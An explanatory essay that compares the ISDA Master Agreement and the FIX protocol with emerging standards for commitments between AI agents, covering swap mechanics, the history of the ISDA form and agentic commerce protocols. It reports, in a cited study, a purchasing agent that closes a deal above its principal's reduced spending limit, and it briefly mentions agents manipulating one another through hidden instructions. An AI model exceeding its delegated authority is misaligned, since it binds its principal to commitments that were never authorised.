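# ISDA contracts and the FIX protocol as models for binding commitments between AI agents

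## Derivatives, trade associations and promises between competitors

An over-the-counter (OTC) derivative is a contract that two parties agree directly with each other, rather than on an exchange, and whose value depends on a price, rate or event. Banks, companies, investment funds and governments use these contracts to pass risks to one another. The market's trade association, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), drafts and publishes the terms that most of the market uses. Electronic trading in shares, bonds and currencies similarly relies on the FIX protocol, a message format that trading firms maintain together. In both cases, competing companies wrote common rules for dealing with one another. Some researchers and software developers now want comparable rules for AI agents, programs that negotiate and act on behalf of different organisations.

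### A ten-year promise

Interest rate swaps are the largest class of OTC derivative. ISDA's *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026) puts their face value at $545.0 trillion at the end of 2025, out of $844.6 trillion for all OTC derivatives.

In a swap of this kind, two parties exchange interest payments on the same sum of money for a set number of years. One pays a fixed rate, and the other pays a floating rate, which moves with a published market rate called the benchmark. The sum, called the notional amount, never changes hands and is used only to calculate the payments. The legal scholar Dan Awrey (2014), in *The Limits of Private Ordering Within Modern Financial Markets*, gives the example of a swap on $100 million in which one side pays 6.5 per cent and the other pays the benchmark plus 2 percentage points. Suppose A pays the fixed rate and B pays the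 floating rate, once a year for ten years. If the benchmark is 4 per cent, A owes $6.5 million and B owes $6 million, so A pays the difference of $500,000. If the benchmark later rises to 6 per cent, B owes $8 million and pays A the difference of $1.5 million.

Suppose B fails at that point, with eight payments still to come. A can look for a replacement, but nobody will accept the old terms. If the market expects the benchmark to stay at 6 per cent, a new counterparty will want a fixed rate of about 8 per cent. A has therefore lost $1.5 million a year for eight years, a total of $12 million, or roughly $9.3 million in present value at a discount rate of 6 per cent. If the benchmark had fallen to 2 per cent instead, A would owe B $2.5 million a year, and B would lose money if A failed.

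A loan works differently, because only the lender can lose if the other side defaults. The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019), part of the international capital rules for banks, draws this contrast, noting that a swap's market value can be positive for either side and changes as markets move. If V is the value of the swap to A, then A's current exposure, also called the replacement cost, is the larger of V and zero, and B's is the larger of −V and zero. A fairly priced swap starts with a V of about zero, so at signing neither party knows which of them will end up depending on the other.

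The notional amount is a poor measure of how much money is at risk. A better one is gross market value, which adds up what all outstanding contracts are worth to whichever side is ahead. ISDA put this at $22.8 trillion at the end of 2025, or 2.7 per cent of the notional total. Firms that are owed this money depend on their counterparties' promises to pay it.

In practice A and B would probably never meet. Each would sign a separate swap with a dealer, a bank that will take either side of a trade and profits from the gap between the prices it quotes. The dealer offsets its risk by trading with another client or, in many cases, with another dealer. Awrey reports that the fourteen largest dealers were parties to about 82 per cent of the notional amount outstanding in June 2010. Banks that compete for the same customers therefore hold long-term promises from one another, and each has reason to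 care what happens when a rival cannot pay.

### Private ordering

Private ordering means rules that market participants write and largely enforce themselves, with the state in a secondary role. The usual argument for it is that firms know best where their transaction costs arise and keep most of the gain from reducing them, so they have good reason to invest in workable rules and to revise those rules when the business changes. Transaction costs are the costs of a trade besides its price, such as those of finding a counterparty (the other side of the contract), judging whether it is sound, negotiating, drafting, and checking that it performs. Lowering these costs also attracts more traders, and a busier market produces better information about prices, which makes trading cheaper still.

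Awrey accepts this argument but identifies three limits to it. Network effects make a standard more valuable with each new user, so a better rival struggles to attract its first users. Path dependency keeps old arrangements in place, because switching can cost more than the improvement is worth. Unequal power lets the firms at the centre of a market, whose business everyone else needs, shape the rules to suit themselves.

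The evidence that wide use makes a contract term hard to replace is thinner than the theory. Awrey relies mainly on work by Stephen Choi and Mitu Gulati on government bonds issued between 1994 and 2003. Many of those bonds required every holder's consent before the borrower could restructure its payments. Issuers moved away from that clause slowly and unevenly, even after Ecuador and Uruguay had found a way around it, which fits the theory. But a borrower might also keep the clause to signal that it expects never to restructure, in which case the clause's survival proves little. Awrey himself says research on the question is scarce. He has a more pointed worry about markets in which the same core firms write the rules, interpret them and stand to gain or lose money from the interpretation, and he compares these firms to referees who bet on the matches they officiate.

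### Contracts and messages

Ten dealers founded ISDA in 1985, and it now has more than 1,000 member institutions in 79 countries, including banks, investment managers, companies, public bodies and law firms. Its central product is the ISDA Master Agreement, a standing contract whose terms govern every later trade between two parties. According to ISDA's anniversary history (2025), each large dealer previously had its own template, and lawyers had to reconcile two templates for every trade. Awrey cites an estimate that more than 90% of OTC derivative transactions now use the Master Agreement. ISDA also drafts model legislation and lobbies governments to make its contracts enforceable.

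FIX (Financial Information eXchange) grew out of a link between the investment bank Salomon Brothers and the fund manager Fidelity in the early 1990s. The FIX Trading Community, a non-profit body with over 300 member firms, now maintains it. Without a common format, a firm had to build a separate connection for each trading partner, so twenty firms that all traded with one another might need 190 interfaces, one for each pair. With FIX, each firm builds to one standard and can add partners with little extra work. The standard covers orders, price quotes, reports of completed trades and much of the administration that follows.

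A contract standard creates obligations. Once A and B have signed the Master Agreement and agreed their swap, those documents oblige B to pay A the $1.5 million and set out what A may do if the money does not arrive. A messaging standard such as FIX carries information about obligations between computers in a form that both can process. A firm may accept an offer by sending a message, but contracts, market rules and law outside the message format determine whether that acceptance binds the firm and what it must pay if it backs out. ISDA also publishes "protocols", but these are legal texts that amend existing contracts and have nothing to do with messaging.

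### AI agents and the problem of going first

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions for someone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which plans again. The person or organisation the agent acts for is its principal. In one of the study's examples, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then cuts the limit to $10,000 during talks with a supplier. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. The supplier now believes it has a sale that the principal never meant to make.

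Such dealings between companies remain uncommon. The businesses that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 mostly kept their agents in-house or confined them to narrow tasks such as answering customers' questions. Dealings between companies would raise an old problem, though, because whichever side performs first can be cheated. *The Agent Economy*, a proposal to build commerce between agents on blockchains, describes one agent hiring another to run a computation. If the job costs the seller $6, is worth $10 to the buyer and is priced at $8, each side stands to gain $2. But if the buyer pays first, the seller can keep the $8 and do nothing, which leaves it $6 better off than doing the work would. If the seller works first, the buyer can take the result without paying. A cautious agent on either side will refuse to go first, and both lose a profitable trade. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025),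 in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, treat this inability to make a believable promise as a main reason why rational parties fail to cooperate.

Banks face the same problem over a ten-year contract, but they know who their counterparties are and expect to deal with them again soon. An agent may exist only for one task. The other side usually cannot inspect how it works, and threats that restrain a human employee, such as dismissal, do not restrain an agent.

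On the whole, AI agents have something like FIX but not much like an ISDA contract. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets them exchange messages and tasks. In *From Conversations to Commitments*, Eberhardt and Habiba (2026) point out that neither settles the commercial terms of a deal or an agent's authority to agree to them. In their example, an airline's agent seeks hotel rooms for stranded passengers. A hotel makes an offer, a compliance service approves it, the hotel revises the offer, and the airline's agent accepts the revision. Even if every message is well formed and every task is complete, nothing establishes that the approval covered the new terms, that the airline had authorised the spending, or that the hotel had set the rooms aside. Newer specifications fill part of this gap. For instance, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)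 lets a counterparty verify what a principal has delegated.

### Four ways to make a promise bind

A binding commitment is a promise that is impossible to break or that leaves whoever breaks it worse off. In the example above, a seller who has taken the money must stand to lose more than $6 by cheating, and a buyer who has received the work must stand to lose more than $8. Law, collateral, reputation and code can each impose that loss.

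The law enforces promises through courts that order the defaulter to pay. Nobody can sue an agent, which is why *The Agent Economy* (2026) dismisses this route, but that doesn't matter if the claimant can sue the agent's principal. Chan and colleagues therefore propose ways to tie an agent's actions to a legally responsible person or company. Cost is harder to overcome, because a lawsuit makes sense over $9.3 million but not over $8.

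Collateral is cash or securities that one party hands over to cover what it might owe. If B gives A more collateral as the swap moves in A's favour, A loses little if B fails and does not have to wait for a court judgment. The same idea suits AI agents. *Tempting the Agent* (2026), an economic analysis of markets in which agents can shed their identities, finds that a stake tied to an agent's business increases how much the agent can lose by misconduct. The drawback is that the money sits idle.

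Reputation holds parties to their promises because breaking them would put future business at risk. This suits dealers, who trade with one another constantly. *Tempting the Agent* ties the strength of reputation for an AI agent to how hard it would be to start over. An agent with a long and valuable record has a lot to lose, while one that can easily take a new name and rebuild its score has very little. Even a long record offers incomplete protection, since an agent can behave well through many small deals and defect on the first large one.

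Code can remove the choice of whether to keep a commitment. *The Agent Economy* describes a scheme in which the buyer deposits its payment in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, which releases the money once the seller submits proof that the computation is done, so neither side has to trust the other. But the program can act only on facts that reach it in digital form, as Chan and colleagues note, and it would need a reliable source of information to settle a dispute over something like the condition of a building. It also has to hold the money in advance, which is simple for an $8 job but much harder for a swap, because nobody knows at the outset which side will owe money or how much.

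Most working arrangements combine several of these, in ways different enough that it helps to ask the same questions of each. Who writes the rules, and who must follow them without having a say? What makes participants keep to the rules when they would gain by breaking them? Who can amend the rules once thousands of contracts contain the same words? Are disputes decided by a court, an arbitrator, a program or, as with ISDA's Determinations Committees, a panel of firms from the market itself? And what must the state provide, through courts, insolvency law and supervision, that the participants cannot provide themselves?

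## How rival dealers agreed on one contract

Salomon Brothers arranged the first modern swap, between IBM and the World Bank, in 1981. Within three years, dealers were trading swaps faster than their lawyers could document them. The two sides of each trade argued over whose contract template to use, which lawyers called the battle of the forms. ISDA's anniversary history describes how these disputes ended, but it relies on the recollections of the founders, who had reason to be proud of the result.

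### The battle of the forms

Traders agreed a swap verbally, sent a confirmation and left the full agreement for later, sometimes months later. Some swaps matured before anyone signed the documents. If one side failed in the meantime, nobody could be certain which terms governed the trade. Many of the arguments over terms concerned minor points, such as how to count the days in an interest period or which holidays to observe. Jeffrey Golden, then a lawyer at the New York firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, recalls that people defended their templates because the wording was familiar, whether or not it was right, and that lawyers had instructions not to change a word.

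It helped the dealers that perhaps two dozen people worldwide worked in swaps, and that they knew one another. In early 1984 Tom Jasper of Salomon contacted his counterparts at other dealers, and in March ten firms met for a day in Palm Beach, Florida, where they tentatively agreed to write a standard contract. When they met again in July and October, this time with lawyers, the agreement broke down because each law firm had written a template for its clients and wanted its own wording as the base. An attempt to merge the in-house agreements into one text looked too much like one bank's form, and the resistance to it nearly ended the project.

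The group then appointed Cravath as drafting counsel. Cravath was Salomon's law firm, and Golden had attended the July meeting on Salomon's behalf, but the other dealers accepted Cravath's work because of how it drafted the text. Golden and his colleague Dan Cunningham went through the existing agreements, picked out their common components and compiled a list of terms that any swap agreement could use. They deliberately made the text look so different that no dealer could tell whether the wording came from its own form. The group saw a first draft in January 1985 and a final one in February.

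### Why nobody gave way

A coordination game shows how sensible firms could fail to agree on a form. Dealers A and B each choose a form without knowing the other's choice. Both want to use the same form, but each would prefer that form to be its own. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B uses A's form | B uses B's form |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's form** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses B's form** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

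If both dealers use A's form, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true if both use B's. The game doesn't determine which of these outcomes they will reach. In another equilibrium, each dealer sometimes insists on its own form and sometimes gives way. Let q be the probability that B insists. A expects 3(1 − q) from insisting and 2q from giving way, and these are equal when q is 3/5. The game is symmetrical, so A also insists with probability 3/5. Each dealer then expects 3 × 2/5 = 1.2.

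That is a poor result for both, because a dealer would get 2 even if both used the rival's form. The figure is low because they often fail to match. Both insist on their own form 36 per cent of the time, and both switch to the other's form another 16 per cent. Yet neither wants to concede, since a dealer who holds out gets 3 if the rival gives in first.

The dealers could also choose a neutral form, which belongs to nobody and would be worth 2.5 to each side. Choosing it favors neither dealer, so each has some reason to expect the other to choose it too. Even if it were worth only 1.5, because both sides' lawyers had to learn unfamiliar wording, it would still beat 1.2. A neutral form is more attractive with ten dealers, because adopting one bank's template would require the other nine to concede. Stalemate is still possible, though, so a neutral form helps only if the dealers come to expect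 one another to use it.

The model overstates how much dealers lost when they could not agree on a form. They still traded, and the trader booked the profit while the back office was left with the risk. That may be why the stalemate lasted until the backlog became alarming. The model also makes the dealers' first solution look bolder than it was. In 1985 they published a set of definitions, which a bank could adopt while keeping its own contract.

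### From dictionary to contract

The Code of Standard Wording, Assumptions and Provisions for Swaps, or Code of SWAPS, ran to 26 pages and covered interest rate swaps in US dollars. Parties could use all or part of it in their own agreements. The dealers asked who should own the copyright only after they had finished the code. They incorporated ISDA on 23 May 1985, partly to hold the copyright so that no single dealer would control the market's basic text. The founders say the backlog began to shrink within weeks.

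An expanded edition in 1986 came closer to being a contract. It added a list of events that could count as a default or end a trade, standard assurances for each party to give, and provisions for cross-border tax.

The next disagreement was between dealers in London and New York. The London dealers needed a contract for swaps between currencies and began drafting one in 1986, while the New York group was still working on the Code. The two groups hardly communicated, and their drafts differed widely when they met in London late that year. They compared the texts clause by clause and, in 1987, published two agreements that were as consistent as they could make them. The New York text covered dollar interest rate swaps under New York law. The London text covered several currencies and let the parties choose English or New York law. Michael Canby, who drafted for the London group, says people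 accepted two documents because the two markets were much less connected than they are now. In terms of the game, a mismatch does little harm to firms that seldom trade with each other. The market soon settled on the London text as the broader framework.

ISDA's members then disagreed about how far to extend the contract. One board member warned that they might end up managing the price risk of used cars. Inside the banks, currency and equity desks did not want their colleagues in interest rates to set terms for them. The 1992 Master Agreement dealt with this by separating the general legal terms, which apply to any kind of derivative, from booklets of definitions for each product, which specialists in each market could write at their own pace. The shared terms let two firms put all their trades under one contract. If either firm defaulted, close-out netting would end all the trades and reduce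 them to a single sum that one firm owed the other.

Japanese banks took longer to persuade. They traded mainly with domestic clients, using a template from the Japanese Bankers Association that most of them already knew. But the template had no provision for close-out netting, and American and British banks asked for an ISDA agreement instead. Akihiro Wani, ISDA's lawyer in Japan, and Akira Watanabe of Mitsubishi Bank worked with a local committee to translate the Master Agreement in the early 1990s. They also pressed the government to recognise netting, which it did in a 1998 law.

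ISDA revised the agreement again in 2002, changing, among other things, how the parties calculate what is owed after a default. A new edition does not change contracts that firms have already signed, so old versions can stay in use for years. When the Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan collapsed in 1998, most of its ISDA contracts still used the 1987 text, although the Master Agreement had come out six years earlier.

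### How the form spread and why it stayed

ISDA's membership grew from ten firms at incorporation to 42 by the end of 1985, 86 in 1987, 205 in 1992 and 493 in 2000. It had passed 1,000 by January 2025. These figures understate how many firms use ISDA's contract, because a firm can sign it without joining. In 1998, when ISDA had 407 members, 1,139 entities, including McDonald's and Qantas, signed up to its amendments for the arrival of the euro.

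Network effects helped the form spread, since firms familiar with it could negotiate with each other more quickly. They also protect it from competitors. Suppose a form's value to a firm is its quality multiplied by the share of counterparties that accept it. If nine in ten accept the ISDA form and one in ten accepts a rival form, the rival must be more than nine times as good for a firm to gain by switching alone. If everyone could switch together, a slight improvement would be enough. Real firms can sign both, so the rival may not need to be that much better, but splitting trades between two contracts usually loses the benefit of netting them against each other.

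Network effects explain only part of the rise. Awrey (2013) reports in *Hardwired Conflicts* that the notional amount of OTC derivatives grew from $3.45 trillion in 1990 to $638.9 trillion in mid-2012, and he partly credits ISDA's work. But banks had also begun to hold swaps on their own books instead of only matching clients, which greatly increased the volume they could trade. Habib Motani, who worked on the 1992 agreement, says regulators' decision in 1995 to lower capital requirements for netted trades finally persuaded many firms, for whom the convenience of a common form had apparently not been enough.

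Awrey argues that this kind of success makes it easier for the core dealers to abuse their position, because smaller firms are unlikely to leave. Mark Brickell, who chaired ISDA from 1988 to 1992, says it never behaved like a medieval guild, because it let newcomers use its documents and compete with its members. Both can be right, since being allowed to use a document doesn't give a firm influence over its wording. Eric Litvack, ISDA's chair until the end of 2024, describes the earlier board as a club for the main dealers. By January 2025, six of the board's 30 members came from investment firms and other clients of the dealers, although users of derivatives made up 47 per cent of ISDA's membership and dealers 21 per cent.

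### Who is drafting terms for AI agents

The companies now writing rules for purchases by AI agents have mostly reached the stage of the Code of SWAPS. They have shared terms for parts of a transaction but no common contract. The Agentic AI Foundation's *How does agentic commerce work* describes specifications from different sponsors, and no single specification covers a full purchase across the web.

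| Specification | Sponsors | What it standardises | Status and evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google, Shopify | How an agent finds out what a merchant supports and shops there | Developed with several major retailers |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) | OpenAI, Stripe | Purchases through ChatGPT | Introduced in 2025; narrowed to product discovery in March 2026 |
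| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Verifiable Intent | Google, Mastercard | Proof of what the user authorised | Donated to the FIDO Alliance, which is still developing its standards |
| Personal Agent Protocol | Meta, Sierra and six partners | How an agent signs in to a company's systems | Announced in October 2026 |
| AGTP-Commerce | One author at Nomotic | Price lists and signed records of deals | Internet draft, expiring 30 December 2026 |

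PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that merchants will support several of these standards and that one is unlikely to win, since many do different jobs. The battle of the forms is more like the rivalry between standards that do the same job. For example, Stripe, Visa, American Express and Mastercard have each devised their own way to give an agent a limited payment credential in place of the customer's card number, and no open standard yet works across their networks.

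AP2 goes furthest towards a shared vocabulary for authority. It defines the roles and duties of the parties in a purchase, including the shopping agent, the merchant and the payment credential provider, and it records the user's approval in a signed document called a mandate. For example, a user who wants a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100 might sign an open mandate containing that condition, which the agent closes once a purchase meets it. The merchant can keep the mandate as evidence for disputes, but AP2 leaves the rules on who bears the loss to the payment networks.

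Google said it gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association for open standards, to keep the protocol community-led and independent of any one platform. The dealers had a similar motive for placing their copyright in ISDA. But AP2 began as Google's text, while the Code of SWAPS did not resemble any dealer's form. The transfer changes who controls later versions of AP2, but rivals may still have to adapt to Google's original choices. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* treats AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting material for the Alliance's members to evaluate, so there is still room to change them.

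Individuals can also propose standards through the Internet Engineering Task Force, which accepts working drafts that expire after six months. Hood (2026), in *AGTP-Commerce*, sets out something closer to an agreement between two agents. The buyer's agent sends a request with a spending limit that its owner has signed. The seller's agent checks the limit, then drafts and signs a record of the price, the work and the period for raising disputes. Either side can cancel until the buyer's agent signs. Hood compares the specification to ISO 20022, a message standard that banks use for payments, and leaves payment and dispute resolution to outside services. The two signatures may well be good evidence of a contract, but the draft is one person's proposal and lacks the group of likely users that backed the Code of SWAPS from the start.

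The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, is the closest equivalent to ISDA as a meeting place for competitors. Ilya Grigorik of Shopify chairs its commerce group and Rahul Bansal of OpenAI is co-chair, so sponsors of the rival protocols UCP and ACP work in the same group. The Agentic AI Foundation gives each of its eight top-tier Platinum members a seat on its technical committee, and Platinum members chair the working groups. As at ISDA, a core of large firms has the most influence over drafting. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) lists Stripe among the companies that joined in one quarter.

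Membership in a group is weak evidence that anyone will use a particular text. Stripe also helped create ACP and a separate payments protocol, and it is a partner in the Personal Agent Protocol. Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes but have also joined a payments alliance formed by the stablecoin company Rain, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Join Rain’s Agentic Commerce Coalition* (2026). Joining several groups takes little commitment and helps a company avoid backing the wrong one, whereas signing an ISDA agreement meant accepting its terms for real trades.

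A contract would have to settle matters that these specifications leave open. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol lets agents label a message as a proposal, an acceptance, a rejection or a counter-offer, according to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026). Two companies can therefore agree that a message is an acceptance and still disagree about whether it binds them. Eberhardt and Habiba point out that the companies need their own framework agreement to decide when a confirmation creates an obligation, and a common understanding of quantities, prices and conditional charges. Neely (2026) observes in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that the Personal Agent Protocol does not determine who is responsible for an agent's mistake. Each pair of companies whose agents trade with one another must still negotiate these terms, as the swap dealers did before 1987.

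## What the ISDA Master Agreement contains

An ISDA contract is a set of documents. Two firms sign some of them once and produce others for every trade. On 5 June 2026, for example, Royal Bank of Canada agreed an interest rate swap with PMF 2026-1 plc, a securitisation company that issues notes to investors. PMF pays a fixed rate every month until February 2031, and the bank pays a floating rate. The public documents for that swap show what each type of document does.

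### From the printed form to a single trade

The bottom layer is ISDA's *2002 Master Agreement* (2002), a 28-page printed text. Its 14 sections contain terms that almost any derivative needs, such as the duty to pay, the statements each side makes about itself, the grounds for ending trades early and how to give notice.

Firms leave the printed text alone and record their choices and changes in the Schedule. Its five parts cover termination, tax, the documents each side must supply, administrative details and anything else the parties want to add. The bank and PMF used theirs to exclude the clause that would have let either end the swap if the other defaulted on its loans elsewhere.

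The next layer, the credit support annex, deals with collateral. Under the English-law version, ISDA's *Credit Support Annex* (1995), the amount due depends mainly on three numbers. The exposure, E, is what one party would receive if all the trades ended that day. The threshold, T, is the amount it will leave unsecured, and H is the collateral it already holds. The other party must then provide a further

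max(E − T, 0) − H

as long as this reaches an agreed minimum. Suppose B would owe A $9.3 million on their swap, the threshold is $2 million and A already holds $6 million. B must hand over another $1.3 million.

Definitions booklets provide the vocabulary for each type of product, and a Confirmation records the terms of one trade. Royal Bank of Canada's *Fixed Rate Swap Confirmation* (2026) incorporates ISDA's 2021 booklet for interest rates. It sets payments for the 16th of each month, subject to the "Modified Following" convention, which is defined in the booklet rather than the Confirmation. Under this convention, a payment that falls on a non-business day moves to the next business day, or to the previous one if the next is in the following month. Since 16 August 2026 was a Sunday, the payment moved to the Monday and the interest period lasted 32 days.

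If the notional amount for that period had been £100 million, the fixed rate 4 per cent and the floating rate 3.75 per cent, PMF would have owed £100 million × 0.04 × 32/365, or £350,685, and the bank would have owed £328,767. Section 2(c) of the printed agreement nets payments due on the same day, in the same currency and under the same trade, so PMF would have paid only the difference of £21,918.

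The two sides saved little on their first swap, because they signed all the documents on the same day. For a second swap, they would need to agree only the amount, the dates, the rates and a few similar details, so firms that trade with each other constantly save far more. They also don't have to wait for the paperwork, since Section 9(e) binds them from the moment they agree the terms, even by telephone, and treats the Confirmation as evidence. This removes much of the uncertainty that the backlog of unsigned contracts caused in the early 1980s.

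When the documents conflict, the more specific text usually prevails. In its training slides on the Schedule, ISDA (2025) puts the Confirmation first, followed by the negotiated part of the collateral annex, the annex's printed text, the Schedule and finally the printed Master Agreement. A Confirmation also overrides the definitions it incorporates, but it prevails only for its own trade. The bank and PMF used this freedom to write their own rule for days when nobody publishes the floating rate. They would take the Bank of England's base rate and add the average recent gap between the two. The ranking lets traders tailor a deal without reopening the main contract, but a careless line in a Confirmation can also displace a term that the firm's lawyers negotiated in the Schedule.

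### One agreement, many trades

Section 1(c) says that the Master Agreement and all Confirmations "form a single agreement", and that the parties would not trade on any other basis. Suppose A and B have two swaps when B becomes insolvent, one worth $5 million to B and the other worth $7 million to A. If these were separate contracts, B's liquidator might collect the $5 million in full and leave A to claim its $7 million alongside B's other creditors. Treating them as one contract supports close-out netting, which would leave B owing A $2 million. In slides on the Master Agreement, ISDA (2025) lists the single agreement as one of its pillars, along with close-out netting and the rule that a firm need not pay while its counterparty is in default.

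### Authority and governing law

Section 3 contains representations, which are statements of fact that each party makes to the other. Each party states that it legally exists, has the power to sign and perform the contract, has any official consents it needs and is not in default. It automatically repeats these statements with every new trade. If a statement is materially false, the other party may be able to end the trades even if it has received every payment. Statements about tax follow separate rules.

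The same technique could help with AI agents. In the purchasing agent example, the supplier could not see that the employer had cut the agent's spending limit during negotiations. In a master agreement between the two companies, the employer could have promised in advance to honor each purchase the agent made. The supplier would then have a claim against the employer that did not depend on the agent's authority.

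Parties to an ISDA agreement support their statements with documents. The bank and PMF each had to supply evidence of their signatories' names, signatures and authority, and PMF also supplied a legal opinion on its capacity to enter the contract. Both stated that they were acting as principals and not as anyone's agent, so it was clear which companies owed the money.

The parties choose the governing law in the Schedule. Most choose English or New York law, although ISDA published versions for Irish and French law in 2018. The choice affects who owns collateral as well as which courts hear a dispute. Under the English-law annex that the bank and PMF signed, whoever receives collateral becomes its owner and owes back equivalent assets. The standard New York annex gives the recipient a security interest, which is a claim over assets that still belong to the other party. ISDA also commissions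 legal opinions on whether its contracts are enforceable, but these cover only the four laws for which it publishes a form, so a firm that picks another law has to get its own advice.

### What firms negotiate

The Schedule prevails over the printed text, so two firms could in principle rewrite anything. But they have good reason to leave the single agreement clause and the netting provisions alone, because banks rely on legal opinions about that wording when they calculate how much capital they need. Firms mostly negotiate over which warning signs let one side end the trades. A bank dealing with a hedge fund might ask for that right if the fund's assets fall by 25 per cent in a month or a particular manager leaves.

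Even in these negotiations, firms mostly use familiar terms. ISDA reviewed more than 3,000 agreements and 50,000 clause samples to build a library of standard wording, which has 42 distinct clauses in more than 130 variants for the Master Agreement. Many firms that thought they were drafting their own wording were probably writing another version of a common clause.

### Complaints about the form

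Clients have long complained that the contract suits dealers. In GlobalCapital's *Alternative Investment Group Blasts ISDA* (2001), the general counsel of the Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, said ISDA was drafting "from the dealers side" and had not answered his association's letter. When the new edition came out, GlobalCapital's *The 2002 ISDA Master Agreement Made Simple* reported that more than 100 ISDA members had reviewed earlier drafts, but members who comment on a draft don't necessarily decide what goes into it. Clarke's *Why corporates are slow to use new Isda standard* reported that many corporate users appeared unwilling to accept the new edition's tighter credit terms.

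One defence, from GlobalCapital's *Do End-Users Benefit From Entering Into ISDA Master Agreements?*, is that the parties can hardly predict whom a provision will help. This works for interest rate changes, which can leave either side owing money. It is less convincing for clauses about creditworthiness, because a small fund is much more likely than a large bank to trigger them. GlobalCapital's *Liquidity & The ISDA Master Agreement* therefore advises smaller customers to focus on limiting the dealer's opportunities to terminate. In another optional clause, each side confirms that it is not relying on the other's advice. This clause is also even-handed in wording, but it mainly protects the dealer, since the client is usually the one who might claim to have received bad advice.

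A client with enough bargaining power can instead get terms that favor it. In the PMF swap, only the bank can be required to provide collateral, and the criteria of the rating agencies Moody's and Fitch determine when and how much. PMF needs good ratings to sell its notes, so the bank had to accept terms it would probably refuse an ordinary client.

Ken Adams, who writes guides to contract drafting, calls the agreement's drafting "pretty ragged" in Adams Drafting's *The 2002 ISDA Master Agreement Isn’t a Contract-Drafting Masterpiece*. He reviewed only the first four pages but found redundant definitions, awkward layout and phrases such as "accurate and true" where "accurate" would do. He would also shorten the single agreement clause to a statement that the documents form one agreement, dropping the words about reliance.

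Several readers of his post objected to that cut. One wrote that the words about reliance make it harder for a firm trying to escape netting to argue that the parties used a common document merely for convenience. Another pointed out that courts have settled the meaning of many clauses, so better prose could create new doubts about existing contracts. These are better reasons for keeping the old wording than for thinking it well written. A group drafting a new contract for AI agents would have no case law to protect and could write more plainly.

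### Turning clauses into data and code

Firms traditionally store their ISDA contracts as text, so it takes a lot of work to find out, for example, how much collateral each counterparty would owe if the market fell. The Common Domain Model is a standard, machine-readable format for describing financial products, trades and the events in a trade's life. Two firms that use it can record the same clause as the same data, although someone still has to translate existing contracts into the format.

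Code could also carry out parts of the contract, and ISDA's *Legal Guidelines for Smart Derivatives Contracts* (2019) examines which ones. Code is well suited to making payments that follow from a date and a formula, but not to making decisions that involve discretion.

| Part of the contract | What code could do | What still needs people |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled payments | Calculate and send the amount due | Decide whether to withhold it if the other side is in default |
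| Payment netting | Offset amounts due on the same day in the same currency | Choose which trades to include |
| Missed payments | Detect the failure and count the days of grace | Give notice and decide whether to end the trades |
| Insolvency | Little, since constant monitoring of local proceedings is inefficient | Find out what has happened and decide how to respond |
| Value of terminated trades | Collect prices and run models | Judge whether the result is commercially reasonable |
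| Disputes | Pause payments and restart them | Negotiate, arbitrate or go to court |

Even to count days of grace, the code would need to know when notice arrived and which days were holidays. In one of ISDA's examples, a bank misses a payment on Monday and receives notice on Tuesday. Wednesday is a public holiday where the bank is based, so the single day of grace is Thursday, and the default occurs on Friday. The code should not then end the trades automatically, because the innocent party may prefer to keep them, especially if ending them would leave that party owing a large sum.

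ISDA recommends letting either side pause automated payments during a dispute. It also suggests a clause under which the natural-language contract prevails over the code if they conflict, or a process for lawyers to check that the code has the right legal effect. The parties must also allocate the new risks that automation creates, including programming errors, cyberattacks and the failure of the company that runs the platform.

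Language models may be more useful for reading contracts than for carrying them out. In May 2025 ISDA published a test of eight models on five clauses from credit support annexes. The models had to find each clause, interpret it and convert it into the Common Domain Model. Several models exceeded 90 per cent accuracy when their prompts included specialised material, such as ISDA's classification of clauses, and some scored 100 per cent on the simpler clauses. The models handled currency clauses well with or without the specialised material, because firms word these clauses similarly. The material helped most with thresholds and minimum transfer amounts, which were harder.

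If a model has a 90 per cent chance of getting each clause right and its errors are independent, it will get all five clauses in a contract right only 59 per cent of the time. A wrong threshold could lead a firm to demand millions too much or too little. Newer models would probably do better, but the test measured only how well models read terms that people had already agreed, not how well they negotiate terms or decide when to enforce them.

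### PACT, a contract format for agents

Hood's specification records a deal between two agents but leaves payment and disputes to outside services. Sharma (2026) makes a fuller proposal in *PACT* (Propose, Agree, Complete, Trust), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in July 2026. It covers the purchase of a task from the first request to the final record.

It begins with a priced commitment. The buyer's agent publishes the task, a deadline and a maximum price, and sellers submit sealed bids. The lowest bidder normally wins but receives the second-lowest price. Each seller does best by bidding its true cost, provided the bidders do not collude. Suppose a job costs a seller $6 and the best rival bid is $8. A bid of $6 wins and earns $8. A bid of $7 would earn no more, and a bid of $9 would lose a profitable job. If the rival had bid $5, the seller could win only by bidding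 less than that, and would then receive $5 for work that cost $6. Sharma prefers this auction to open negotiation, in which one agent might manipulate another through persuasion or hidden instructions.

Both agents then sign a contract that identifies the parties, the task, the price, the method of checking the work and the period for challenges. The buyer deposits the price with a facilitator, a service that carries out the contract's terms without discretion, and the seller deposits a bond.

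The facilitator normally pays as soon as the seller delivers, despite the emphasis on verified completion. Anyone can then challenge the work before the deadline by submitting evidence of the agreed kind. For software, this could be a record showing that the code fails when rerun. For subjective work, a panel of arbiters with their own money at stake decides. If a challenge succeeds, any payment the seller has not yet spent is reversed, and the seller loses its bond.

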